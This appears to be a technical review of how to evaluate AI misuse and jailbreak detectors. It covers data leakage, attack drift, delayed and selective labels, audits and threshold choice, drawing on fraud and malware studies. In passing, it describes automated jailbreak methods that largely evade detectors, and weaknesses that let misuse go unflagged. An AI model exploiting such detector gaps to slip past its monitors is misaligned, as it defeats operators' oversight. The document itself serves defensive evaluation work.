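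They also tried retraining the detector every week. In the cheaper version, called self-training, the current detector labeled the week's new prompts, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct. They scored each detector on the following week's prompts before training any later version on them, a method called test-then-train evaluation.

| Detector | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
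|---|---|---|
| Fixed after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Piet and colleagues did not run a shuffled test, but their results limit how much shuffling could have raised recall. Recall can't exceed 100%, so at an FPR of 0.1%, shuffling could add at most 4.2 percentage points for the fixed detector and 0.3 for the weekly one. Training on future attacks adds little if the operator would already have seen most of them by last week. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the operator retrains to judge how misleading a shuffled result is.

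Self-training depends on a good initial training set. When that set covered one week instead of a month, the self-trained detector's recall at 1% FPR was 97.5%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. With human labels, recall was 99.8%.

Self-training also depends on attacks changing gradually. Piet and colleagues tested their continuously trained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods absent from the dataset. Among attacks that produced harmful replies, it caught only 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. If such attacks arrived in real traffic, the detector would label most of them harmless and then train on those wrong labels.

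### How far can the jailbreak result be trusted?

The benign prompts in JailbreaksOverTime come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, while the harmful ones are jailbreaks taken mainly from a website and online forums where people shared them. Most of these jailbreaks had a blank for the harmful question, which Piet and colleagues filled with questions from other datasets.

As with Hu and colleagues' data, a detector can learn to tell the sources apart. Because the sources stay the same all year, the detector would keep doing well even if it learned nothing useful about new attacks. The true decline could therefore be steeper than the measured one.

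Many jailbreaks in the dataset also share a template. Piet and colleagues produced 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing ten a day from 76 templates, favoring popular or fast-rising ones, so each template appears about 40 times on average. A template from the training month can return in the test months with a new harmful question, which again makes the fixed detector's task easier.

Piet and colleagues may also have made the test harder by dating each template's arrival to the day its net votes on the website peaked and ignoring earlier votes. Nobody could have known on that day that the votes had peaked. An operator would probably have met the template earlier and could have trained on it, so this dating may make attacks look newer than they were.

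The rise to 5.5% is also imprecise. Over ten training runs, the fixed detector's average recall was uncertain by about two percentage points, and Piet and colleagues ran their separate test on the last month just once. The gain from weekly retraining is better supported, because the retrained detectors varied by less than 0.1 points.

The prompts are all about three years old, and each is a single message whose writer is assumed not to have been trying to evade this detector. Attackers who use a current AI model to rewrite a blocked prompt could produce new variants much faster. The study is good evidence that jailbreak detectors get worse over time, but a poor basis for predicting how quickly that will happen in 2026.

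### Templates on both sides of the split

Template reuse can make a shuffled test almost meaningless. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injections, instructions an attacker places in text for an AI system to process. On a random split, the detector reached an F1 of 100% with every random seed, but 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The paper concludes that this test can't measure how well the detector handles new types of attack.

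Evaluators can reduce the problem by grouping related prompts and keeping each group on one side of the split. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for catching models that cheat on their tasks, groups items by a digital fingerprint of the prompt. This keeps identical prompts on the same side, but nearly identical ones can still be separated because changing a single character produces a different fingerprint.

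Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, use a looser rule to evaluate their own detector on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They group two prompts if both came from the same longer text, or if their overlap in five-character fragments (the number found in both prompts divided by the number found in either) reaches about 0.8. If prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, all three go into one group.

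They then run cross-validation twice, once splitting individual prompts at random and once keeping each group together. They estimate the "leakage premium" as the difference in F1. The check is useful, but their headline F1 of 97.4%, at an FPR of 1%, comes from the random split.

The grouping also misses paraphrases, translations and encoded text, as Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge, so a premium of zero would show only that near-copies had not helped the detector. Neither version orders the prompts by date, so the detector can still train on newer attacks and be tested on older ones.

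One of their other checks can't detect leakage. They compared the detector's existing predictions with randomly shuffled labels, found that the score fell to chance, and took this as evidence against leakage. But even a detector that had memorised every test item would score at chance against shuffled labels.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) goes further and withholds entire datasets from training. It trains simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation. It was 0.912 over all datasets when each dataset was tested with a classifier trained only on the others. Across four models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

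Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset is enough to know the label. Fomin found that a classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Classifiers evidently pick up differences between sources easily, which makes the mixed sources in JailbreaksOverTime more worrying.

Fomin's gap measures the effect of changing the data source, not the effect of time passing. A new dataset may differ from the training data much more than next month's traffic will. The AUC of 0.912 also combines scores from separately trained classifiers. These may use the scale from 0 to 1 differently, which could lower the AUC even if each classifier ranked its own prompts well.

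### Should repeated attacks stay in the test?

Copies of training examples can also end up in the test set when data is split by date. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two studies that had ordered their data by date. Many test apps were still identical or nearly identical to training apps after being converted into the numbers a detector takes as input.

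In one of the studies, a random forest beat a graph neural network on the full test set, but the neural network did better after the researchers removed the near-copies. The random forest's lead had come from apps that a detector could classify by matching them to old ones.

But an operator can't remove copies from real traffic. Liu, Caragea and their co-authors therefore distinguish these copies from temporal leakage. Training on future data always makes a test unrealistic, because a deployed detector could never do it, whereas old attacks do return. They built a detector that looks up the labels of near-copies and uses the trained model only for the rest. With this setup, the neural network outperformed the random forest on the full test set too.

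An evaluation of a misuse detector should keep repeated attacks in the overall result and report new ones separately. Suppose 90% of attacks reuse a known template, and the detector catches 99% of those but only 40% of new attacks. Its overall recall of 93% is correct, but readers can't tell from it that the detector misses most new attacks.

### Neighbouring windows

A detector that follows a conversation often reads a moving window, such as the last five turns, so consecutive windows share four turns. If an evaluator randomly assigns 80% of windows to training, each of a test window's two neighbours has an 80% chance of being in the training set, and the chance that at least one of them is there is 96%.

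*The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies that used such windows to analyse dialogue. Four reported splitting the data by window, and 22 did not clearly state how they had split it. The problem is therefore uncommon among the studies that clearly described their split, but more than a quarter of the 78 can't be checked.

Their own experiments show that the overlap doesn't always raise the score. The task was to predict what kind of thing a speaker would do next, such as ask a question or make an offer. Adding the preceding window and its label to the training data helped a simple word-based classifier when the speaker did the same kind of thing again, and hurt it when the speaker did something different. The overall effect is

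Δ = *π* Δ_same + (1 − *π*) Δ_change

where *π* is the share of cases in which the label stays the same. In a collection of customer-service dialogues, the effects were +0.0285 and −0.0129 on a scale from 0 to 1, and *π* was only 13.5%. The overall effect was therefore about −0.007, so this leak would have made the classifier look slightly worse. A fine-tuned neural network showed no clear effect, which suggests that the damage depends on how readily a detector copies its neighbours.

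In misuse detection, labels change much less often. Suppose a ten-turn conversation becomes harmful at turn seven and stays harmful. A detector that copies the previous turn's label is right on eight of the nine turns that have a predecessor. Its one error is at turn seven, when the harm begins and the operator most needs a flag. If every turn has the label of the whole conversation, copying is always right, and the results no longer show that the detector misses the onset.

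Evaluators can prevent this by assigning whole conversations to the training or test set before cutting them into windows. Related conversations from the same user should also go in the same set.

Shuffling windows cut from the same recording can inflate a detector's results even when attackers have no time to change their methods. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) divided recordings of power-grid attacks into half-second windows. Its detector averaged an F1 of 0.96 on shuffled windows and 0.88 ± 0.06 when trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones. Each type of attack came from one recording lasting only minutes, so the gap is more likely to come from the similarity of neighbouring windows than from a change in the attacks.

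### The evidence that shuffling matters little

The largest comparison found a much smaller effect than *TESSERACT*. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured several kinds of leakage on 2,047 tabular datasets, then ran a separate experiment on data with a time column. Only 14 non-financial datasets had genuine timestamps. Shuffling raised the AUC by an average of 0.023 on these datasets, and the effect was positive on just 57% of them.

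To separate the effect of time from that of training set size, Roth compared a walk-forward test with a test on shuffled data that used training sets of the same sizes. In a walk-forward test, the detector is trained on the earliest data and tested on the next block, which is then added to the training data for the next round. The early rounds have little training data, so the detector may do badly in them for reasons unrelated to time.

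The method also passed a check on 92 sets of currency prices, where past prices should barely help predict later ones. The average difference was −0.006.

Of these examples, card fraud is most like misuse detection, because fraudsters also adapt. Shuffling raised the AUC by 0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 transactions, but by 0.013 on the full set of about 284,000 with training size controlled for. If the average of 0.023 includes the subsample's figure, using the full set's figure instead would lower the average to about 0.015.

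These results are a good reason not to assume that every shuffled evaluation is badly wrong. They don't contradict the Android results, though, because AUC and F1 respond differently to drift. Suppose all malware scores fall from 0.8 to 0.45 over a year while harmless apps stay at 0.1. The AUC remains 1, because malware still scores higher than harmless apps. But if the operator keeps the threshold at 0.5, recall and F1 both fall from 100% to zero.

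Fourteen datasets is also a small sample, and it includes subjects such as electricity prices and road safety, where nobody is trying to evade a detector. Roth leaves open whether the findings apply to text. The 0.023 shows that shuffling can have a small effect, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect for a jailbreak detector.

### Leakage, drift and training size

A detector may do worse in date order because it can no longer train on future attacks, because the attacks have changed, or because it has less training data. The drop from 0.91 to 0.58 that Pendlebury and colleagues reported combines all three effects. Their shuffled runs each trained on about 117,000 apps from three years, while the time-ordered run trained only on apps from 2014.

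These causes call for different responses. Leakage is a fault in the evaluation, so the evaluator should correct the test. Drift is a change in the world, so the operator can retrain the detector. A shortage of data may ease as the operator collects more.

An evaluator can separate them by keeping one test set, such as a random half of October's traffic, and changing only the training data:

| Training sets to compare | What the difference measures |
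|---|---|
| Equal-sized samples from the whole year and from before October | The benefit of seeing October's other attacks and later ones |
| Equal-sized samples from September and from January | The cost of using an older detector |
| A large and a small sample from the same months | The effect of training size |

Leakage and drift are still connected. If attacks never changed, samples from before and after October would be equally useful, and training on future data would bring no advantage. Roth's control for training size doesn't fully separate the two, because the shuffled training sets contain both future data and more data from around the time of each test item.

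A time-ordered test can understate a detector's performance. Training on data from 2014 and testing on data through the end of 2016 is realistic only for an operator who leaves the detector unchanged for two years. For an operator who retrains weekly, the test should use a new detector each week, trained on all the data available at that time.

### When the language model has already read the attacks

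Putting the fine-tuning data in date order doesn't rule out leakage if the underlying language model came later. Piet and colleagues trained their fixed detector only on jailbreaks from the first month, but they built it on a model from 2024. By then, the later jailbreaks had been on public websites for months. The model's training data may have included them, along with posts explaining what they were for. If so, a detector that an operator could have built in early 2023 would have deteriorated faster than theirs.

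The problem affects most detectors built on language models. Goehausen and Sousa write that well-known prompt-injection datasets "almost certainly" appear in the training data of any modern detector of this kind, including their own detector and its competitors.

An evaluator can't solve this by telling the model to ignore what it learned later. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could reason as if it were an earlier date. In one task, the model had to assume the date was 1 September 2022 and predict Meta's share price a year later. After checking that the model had learned the real price, the researchers counted any prediction within 3% of it as leakage.

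They also asked for the dates of disasters and other surprising events that happened after the assumed date, and for facts and research papers available before a cut-off. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families frequently used later knowledge. The leakage persisted across five ways of prompting, including an explicit instruction not to use later information and a request for the model to check its own answer. Leakage was more common when the model had memorised more of the material.

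The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, are now old. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but they may also have memorized more. A model could occasionally predict a share price accurately by luck, but it is very unlikely to guess the exact date of an unforeseeable disaster.

The same leak would be harder to notice in a misuse detector, because detectors usually output only a score. A high score looks the same whether the model memorized the jailbreak from a forum or identified the request as harmful from its content.

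An operator who deploys a 2026 model may legitimately benefit from its training on text about the jailbreaks of 2023, since some users will try them again. But it is a mistake to treat the model's recall on those jailbreaks as an estimate of its recall on attacks that nobody has invented yet, or of what an operator could have achieved in 2023.

To reconstruct past performance, an evaluator needs a base model whose training ended before the test period. To estimate future performance, the evaluator can keep the current model and follow Evertz and colleagues' advice to test on newer data. That may leave little data. If the model's training ended four months ago, only four months of attacks qualify. Each time the operator moves to a newer base model, some of the old test data may become unusable.

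Evertz and colleagues showed that adding test items during fine-tuning can raise F1 considerably, but none of the studies discussed here measured how much pretraining on old attacks helps a misuse detector. An evaluator could estimate this by comparing recall on attacks from just before and just after the base model's cut-off. Ordinary drift would probably cause part of any fall, so the evaluator would also need to make the same comparison with a detector trained from scratch on the same dated examples. If recall fell by ten percentage points for the language-model detector and by four for the other, the six-point difference would be a rough estimate of how much pretraining on the earlier attacks had raised recall.

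## When do the true labels arrive, and which cases get one?

Even when an evaluator puts all the training data before the test data, the training labels can still include verdicts that nobody had when the test period began. A message sent on 3 March may get its verdict on 20 March, in September, or never. Banks faced this problem long before AI companies did, because they often learn about card fraud weeks after the payment.

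### Two ways a bank learns about fraud

A bank's detector scores card payments and sends the riskiest to investigators, who phone the cardholders and label each payment fraudulent or genuine. The investigators have time for only a few alerts a day. The other labels depend on customers, who may notice a fraudulent payment on their statement days or weeks later and dispute it. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the bank treats it as genuine.

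*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, models this process formally. On day *t*, a detector trained the day before ranks that day's payments, and investigators check the *k* riskiest. By the end of the day, the bank has the investigators' labels for recent alerts, plus a label for every payment from day *t* − δ or earlier, where δ is the label delay.

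The researchers set *k* to 100 payments a day and δ to 7 days. Their 2013 data has about 160,000 payments a day, so investigators would check one in 1,600. The bank would have no labels for the other payments from the past week. Most earlier studies had assumed that every label arrived immediately.

The investigators' labels are so few that they have little influence on a single detector trained on all the available labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one detector on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their scores. Alert precision, the share of checked alerts that turn out to be fraud, rose from 56.3% to 69.7% on the 2013 data and from 55.9% to 65.7% on the 2014 data.

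In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), the same researchers repeated the test on more than 75 million payments. The table shows results for the larger of their two datasets, which covers 54.8 million payments from August 2014 to May 2015.

| Labels used for training | Alert precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' and delayed labels, in separate detectors | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Investigators' labels only | 0.73 | 0.87 |
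| All labels from the past week, with no delay | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Investigators' and delayed labels, pooled | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Delayed labels only | 0.57 | 0.94 |

The separate detectors even beat the one in the third row, which had labels no real bank could have had so soon. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think this is because investigators label risky payments, which are the ones a detector has to rank correctly to produce good alerts. AUC depends on the ranking of all payments, most of them ordinary, so it favours the unrealistic detector.

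The table also shows roughly how much better a detector looks when the evaluator ignores the delay. The detectors in the third and last rows both trained on about a week of fully labelled payments, but the data in the last row was a week older. Alert precision was 0.63 with immediate labels and 0.57 with delayed ones. On the 2013 data, the figures were 0.58 and 0.50.

### Old files with new labels

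The effect can be much larger. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) measured it on 1.1 million files that people submitted to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. The files date from January 2012 to June 2014.

Antivirus products often miss new malware at first and recognise it later. About eight months after collection ended, Miller and colleagues therefore rescanned any file with fewer than ten detections. They counted a file as malware if at least four of 32 products flagged it. They then trained a new detector every week and tested it on the following week's files.

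With the labels available at the time of training, the detector caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With the final labels and the files still in date order, it caught 91%. Shuffling the files as well added only about one percentage point. Almost all of the inflation therefore came from the labels, and fixing only the split would have removed very little of it. Weekly retraining may explain why training on future files added so little.

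Miller and colleagues also tested what would happen if the final labels arrived after a fixed delay:

| When the final training labels arrive | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 92% |
| 1 week after the file first appears | 84% |
| 4 weeks after the file first appears | 80% |
| Never; only the scans available at the time | 76% |

The middle two rows are optimistic, because antivirus products may take longer than four weeks to recognise some malware.

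The early labels were wrong mostly because they missed malware. Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while only 0.25% lost that many. An operator who trains on early labels will therefore train on some malware labeled as harmless, and a realistic test has to include those wrong labels in the training set.

The test labels, by contrast, should be as mature as possible. According to a study that Miller and colleagues cite, antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. If an evaluator froze the test labels after a week, 28% of the malware would count as harmless. The detector would get a false positive for each of those files it caught and no penalty for the ones it missed.

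### A week between training and testing

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* shows how to allow for label delay when the data has no label dates. This online textbook uses simulated card payments and divides three weeks of 2018 as follows:

| Dates | Use |
|---|---|
| 25–31 July | Training |
| 1–7 August | Gap, while the training labels arrive |
| 8–14 August | Test |

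Suppose an evaluator drops the gap and tests on 1–7 August instead. If labels take seven days to arrive, then on the morning of 1 August the bank has labels only for payments up to 24 July, so it has none for the training week yet.

For example, a thief uses a stolen card on 30 July, and the bank learns of the fraud on 6 August. Without the gap, a detector scoring payments on 2 August has already learned from that fraud. It may then recognise other payments by the same thief, using a label that a real detector would not have had before 6 August.

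The handbook acknowledges that a one-week delay is a simplification, since customers report some frauds quickly and others stay hidden for months. Suppose a fraud occurs on 28 July and the customer reports it on 20 September. The final dataset labels it as a fraud in the training week, but a bank training its model on 8 August would have treated it as a genuine payment, so the label leaks despite the gap. A fixed gap can also make the test too hard, because it discards the labels that investigators return on the same day.

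An evaluator who has the date of each label can avoid both errors by reconstructing the labels as they stood on 8 August. If the dates are missing, a fixed gap is the next best choice, and the evaluator can repeat the test with a longer gap to see how much the result changes.

The handbook's *Validation strategies* leaves the same gap between the training data and the data used for tuning. To choose settings for the test above, the developer would train a model with each setting on data from 11–17 July and compare the models on data from 25–31 July.

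### Cards and shops with a history

A bank blocks a card once it knows a thief has used it. If the card's later payments stay in the test set, a detector can score well by recognising cards the bank has already dealt with. The code in the handbook's *Shared functions* therefore removes defrauded customers from the test, only once the bank would have known about the fraud. A customer with a fraud on 1 August is still in the test on 8 August and leaves it on 9 August.

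The simulated data has about 85 frauds a day, or roughly 600 a week, but only 385 remain in the test week after the removal. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had too few frauds to remove so many, so in their 2017 study they hid the card number from the detector instead.

In a misuse evaluation, the equivalent step is to drop an account's conversations starting on the day the operator would have closed it. If the same person opens a new account, the new account's conversations should stay in, because the operator would still have to catch them.

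Inputs based on earlier labels must allow for the delay too. In *Baseline feature transformation*, the handbook gives each payment terminal a risk score, the share of its recent payments that were fraudulent. The scoring period ends seven days before the payment being assessed, so the seven-day score for a payment on 15 August covers 1–8 August.

Suppose a terminal had 15 payments in that period, one of them fraudulent, and 25 in the following week, five of them fraudulent. The delayed risk score is 1/15, or about 7%. Without the shift it would be 5/25, or 20%, but on 15 August the bank does not yet know about those five frauds. The handbook's rolling counts also include the current payment, so without the shift the detector's input would include the label it is supposed to predict.

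A misuse detector might similarly use the share of an account's past conversations that reviewers have confirmed as harmful. For a conversation on 3 March, that share must reflect only the verdicts reviewers had reached by then.

### Links that did not exist yet

Fraud detectors can also use the network of transactions, for example by counting how many other transactions each one connects to. If an evaluator calculates these features from the complete network, later connections can affect an earlier transaction's score.

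In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), Khaleghpour and McKinney prevent this by using only connections that existed at each time step. They tested the method on Elliptic, a public dataset of Bitcoin transactions with 49 time steps, training on steps 1–34, tuning on steps 35–41 and testing on steps 42–49. The AUC was 0.977 on the tuning data and 0.853 on the test data.

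This fall does not measure leakage, because both figures come from features restricted to past connections, and Khaleghpour and McKinney did not run a version that used future ones. Elliptic would also be a poor dataset for that comparison. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that no connections run between different time steps, so excluding future ones can change little. The network features also barely mattered, as the test AUC was 0.847 without them.

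Drift is a more likely cause. A darknet market closed at step 43, near the start of the test period. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) reports that all methods then performed poorly because the illicit transactions had suddenly changed. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) also names the closure as a source of drift. Tuning may have raised the 0.977 slightly, but it probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

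The rule is still useful for misuse detectors that link accounts. If an operator discovers on 20 March that two accounts share a payment card, that link must not affect a score from 3 March.

### Misses that nobody sees

Some card frauds never get a correct label, because no investigator checks them and no customer notices them. Researchers call labels selective when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who keeps a defendant in jail, so that nobody can find out whether that person would have reoffended before trial. Lenders have the same problem, and studies have found that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a credit model's accuracy for all applicants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the affected fields.

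If reviewers at an AI company check only flagged conversations, they can confirm only the misuse that the detector caught. Measured recall is then 100%, however much the detector missed. Measured precision is still correct if the reviewers are right.

Missed cases also affect the next detector if the operator treats unflagged conversations as harmless training examples, as can happen with Piet and colleagues' self-training.

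*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this kind of loop mathematically. In one example, a range of models accept only one type of case, and every accepted case has the same outcome. The decision-maker sees the same labels whichever of these models is in use, and learns nothing about the rejected cases.

Statistical corrections often fail here (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*). In 2017, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried one on the detector trained only on investigators' labels, giving more weight to payments that had been unlikely to get a label, but alert precision fell from 0.73 to 0.68. They attribute the drop to the correction giving the least weight to the most likely frauds, because investigators check payments that look fraudulent. The comparison is imperfect because the corrected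 detector also used a different version of the training algorithm.

The correction did work when payments were selected at random from those above €500. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the available labels support a single estimate instead of a range. Among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of getting a label must not depend on the true outcome. That chance must also be clearly above zero for every kind of case. A random audit of unflagged conversations meets both by design.

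### What a small random audit can show

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations in a month. Its detector flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm 400 as misuse. Reviewers also read a random sample of the 999,000 unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases the detector missed.

If they read 2,000 and find one case of misuse, the estimated number of misses is 999,000/2,000, or about 500. Estimated recall is then 400/900, or 44%. But this estimate rests on a single case, so the 95% confidence interval for the number of misses runs from about 13 to 2,800.

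| Unflagged conversations read | Misuse found | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 100% | 18–100% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 44% | 13–97% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 44% | 30–63% |

The smaller audit shows that the apparent 100% is unproven, but not whether the detector is good or bad. The larger one shows that the detector probably misses at least a third of the misuse.

When misuse is this rare, reviewers' mistakes can greatly distort estimated recall. If they mislabel one in 1,000 harmless conversations as misuse, the larger audit will produce about 20 false cases alongside the 10 real ones, and estimated recall will fall to 21%. A second reviewer should therefore check every conversation labeled as misuse, which takes little time because there are so few.

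The operator can save effort by reading more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 19,000 conversations scored just below it and 980,000 scored low, and reviewers read 1,000 from each group. If they find 20 cases in the first group and none in the second, the first group contains about 380 misses, and the second could still contain up to 3,600 misses. This method works well for near misses, but a detector may give a new kind of attack a low score.

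Dal Pozzolo and colleagues rejected random checks for card fraud because investigators would ignore requests to look at payments that were probably genuine. Each random check also takes time away from checking a riskier payment. With fraud at 0.24% of payments, ten random checks a day would find about one fraud every six weeks.

This objection is weaker for an AI company. A bank's customers report many of the frauds its detector missed, but somebody who gets working malware from a chatbot has no reason to complain. Another drawback of random audits is that reviewers have to read private conversations, almost all of which are harmless. A language model could read them first, but the audit would then miss any misuse the model failed to recognise.

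### How AI companies learn about misuse

An AI company can get labels from several sources, each covering different cases:

| Source | Cases it can find | When the label arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Review of flagged accounts | Misuse that a detector caught | After the flag, when a reviewer has time |
| Reports from users or victims | Harm that somebody notices and connects to the service | After the harm |
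| Threat investigations | Campaigns that investigators uncover | Sometimes after weeks of misuse |
| A newer classifier run on old logs | Misuse that the newer classifier recognises | When the operator runs it |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals stole a customer's API key, which gives software access to the model, and used it for about three weeks. In another, hacktivists ran a month-long campaign using stolen keys.

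These durations show that misuse can continue for weeks, but they are not label delays. Calculating a delay requires the date of each harmful conversation and the date Anthropic confirmed it, and Anthropic's account of the three-week case gives neither. The published cases are also a poor sample for estimating a typical delay, because Anthropic chose them for being its most notable and novel.

Stolen keys can also make labels wrong. The hacktivist mixed their own traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners. If an operator bans an account and labels all its conversations as misuse, it will mislabel some of the owner's harmless work. Reviewers would have to separate the owner's conversations from the hacktivist's before anyone used them for training or testing.

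Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigations found these accounts, so the dataset omits any account that escaped both. If the safeguards had found 700 of the 832, their apparent recall would be 84%, but their true recall would be lower if other accounts had gone unnoticed. The dataset is useful for studying how known attackers behave, but an operator would need a random audit to estimate how many attackers it had missed.

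### When a newer policy judges old conversations

Running a newer classifier on old logs can label every conversation, including ones the old detector missed. But the classifier may apply rules that did not exist when the conversations took place.

Suppose 100 conversations in March broke the rules then in force, and the detector flagged 90 of them. In June the operator adopts a stricter policy and relabels the March logs. Another 100 conversations now count as misuse, and the detector had flagged only 10 of them. Its recall for March falls from 90% to 50% solely because the labels changed.

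The 90% figure correctly measures how well the detector enforced the March policy. The 50% figure measures how well it would enforce the new policy, which helps the operator decide whether to replace the detector. Each label therefore needs a record of the policy used to assign it and the date it became available.

The June labels are legitimate training data for a detector built in July. But if an evaluator trains a detector on them and then tests it as if it had been running in April, the detector has learned from verdicts and a policy that did not exist then.

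A newer classifier may also share the old detector's blind spots, especially if its developers trained it on the old detector's flags. If both miss the same attack, the rerun will label it harmless and the old detector will appear correct. Miller and colleagues noticed a similar circularity in their malware labels. An antivirus product's own verdict counted towards the final label, so a file it wrongly flagged was more likely to be labelled malware. An operator can look for shared blind spots by having people review a random sample of the conversations that both classifiers passed.

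## How can an alert threshold borrow from the test data?

An evaluator can leak information when choosing the threshold, even if the training data and labels are correctly dated. An operator running a detector in April must fix its threshold by 31 March, but an evaluator who already has April's scores and labels can try every threshold and report the one that worked best.

### What each practice assumes

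Test data can influence the choice of alert threshold in at least six ways. In each case, the published result depends on information that a real operator would not have.

| Practice | What the operator would have to know |
|---|---|
| Reporting the best F1 over all thresholds | Which threshold will suit the coming traffic |
| Reading recall at a fixed FPR off the test curve | How the detector will score harmless traffic that has not arrived yet |
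| Tuning the threshold separately for each test dataset | Which dataset each live conversation resembles, and the labels for that dataset |
| Keeping the training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that did best on the test | The test labels, while training is still going on |
| Normalising or clustering scores over the whole test period | Every score in the period, before the first decision |
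| Taking the top *k* alerts from a finished stream | Whether higher scores will come later |

The best F1 can hide drift completely. In the earlier malware example, drift lowered every malicious app's score below the operator's threshold of 0.5. An evaluator who reports the best F1 would move the threshold to 0.3 and publish an F1 of 100%.

Recall at a fixed FPR at least specifies an operating point. Goehausen and Sousa, for example, report a single result at an FPR of 1%. But if an evaluator sets the threshold by ranking the harmless test items, the FPR is 1% by construction, and the test can't show whether an operator would have hit that target.

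Tuning the threshold separately for each dataset is reasonable if the operator can tell the cases apart, for example because a coding assistant and a medical chatbot are separate products. If one service receives both kinds of conversation, the evaluator should test one threshold on the mixture.

Leakage through normalisation is easier to overlook. Suppose an evaluator divides all of April's raw scores by the month's highest score, 100, so a raw score of 40 on 3 April becomes 0.4. If the score of 100 came on 28 April, nobody could have calculated that 0.4 on 3 April.

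Gurjar and Camp (2026) avoid this problem in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*. They predict surges in the alerts from a university's network, where a surge is any rate above the 95th percentile. They calculate that percentile from the first 70% of the period and keep it fixed for the rest. Each label depends on alerts up to 30 minutes ahead, so they also drop the data within 30 minutes of the split.

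A monthly top 100 has the same fault as April's normalised scores. An attack on 2 April with the month's 90th-highest score would count as caught, but reviewers could not have known that day that it would finish in the top 100. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' daily ranking of card payments is more realistic if investigators can wait until the end of the day.

### Ranking or forecast?

Evaluators can still use these numbers to compare detectors. If two detectors each get their best threshold on the same test, the one with the higher F1 probably separates harmful from harmless items better on that data. The comparison is fair only if both had the same access to the test data and the same number of attempts, since Lyu's results with random detectors show how much taking the best of 41 results can inflate a score. AUC doesn't require a threshold, but an evaluator can still inflate it by using the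 test data to choose a checkpoint.

FPR and recall are not fair forecasts when the threshold was chosen on the test data. A claim that a detector will catch 95% of misuse next month at an FPR of 0.1% depends on a threshold that the operator has to fix this month. To support that claim, the evaluator has to choose the threshold on earlier data and report the FPR and recall it produces on later data, even if the FPR misses its target.

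### How precise is an FPR of 0.1%?

If a detector with a fixed threshold wrongly flags 2 of 2,000 harmless turns, its estimated FPR is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.012% to 0.36%. On a service with ten million turns a day, nearly all of them harmless, that could mean 1,200 to 36,000 false alerts a day.

| False alarms | Harmless turns tested | Estimated FPR | 95% interval | False alerts a day |
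|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 0–0.18% | 0–18,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.01–0.36% | 1,200–36,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.06–0.15% | 6,100–15,400 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.09–0.11% | 8,700–11,500 |

Two thousand benign prompts is a realistic size for a test, since Piet and colleagues' jailbreak dataset averages roughly that many per month. An operator planning how many reviewers to hire would need a much larger sample, which is usually easy to get because harmless traffic is plentiful.

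The intervals assume that turns are independent. False flags cluster within conversations, so the true interval is wider if the 2,000 turns come from only 200 conversations.

They also assume that the evaluator fixed the threshold beforehand. Suppose instead that they choose a threshold that gives an FPR of 0.1% on these same 2,000 turns. To get the highest recall, the evaluator will pick the lowest threshold that flags only two of them, which is the third-highest score. A new harmless turn from the same traffic is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 3 in 2,001 chance of scoring above the threshold.

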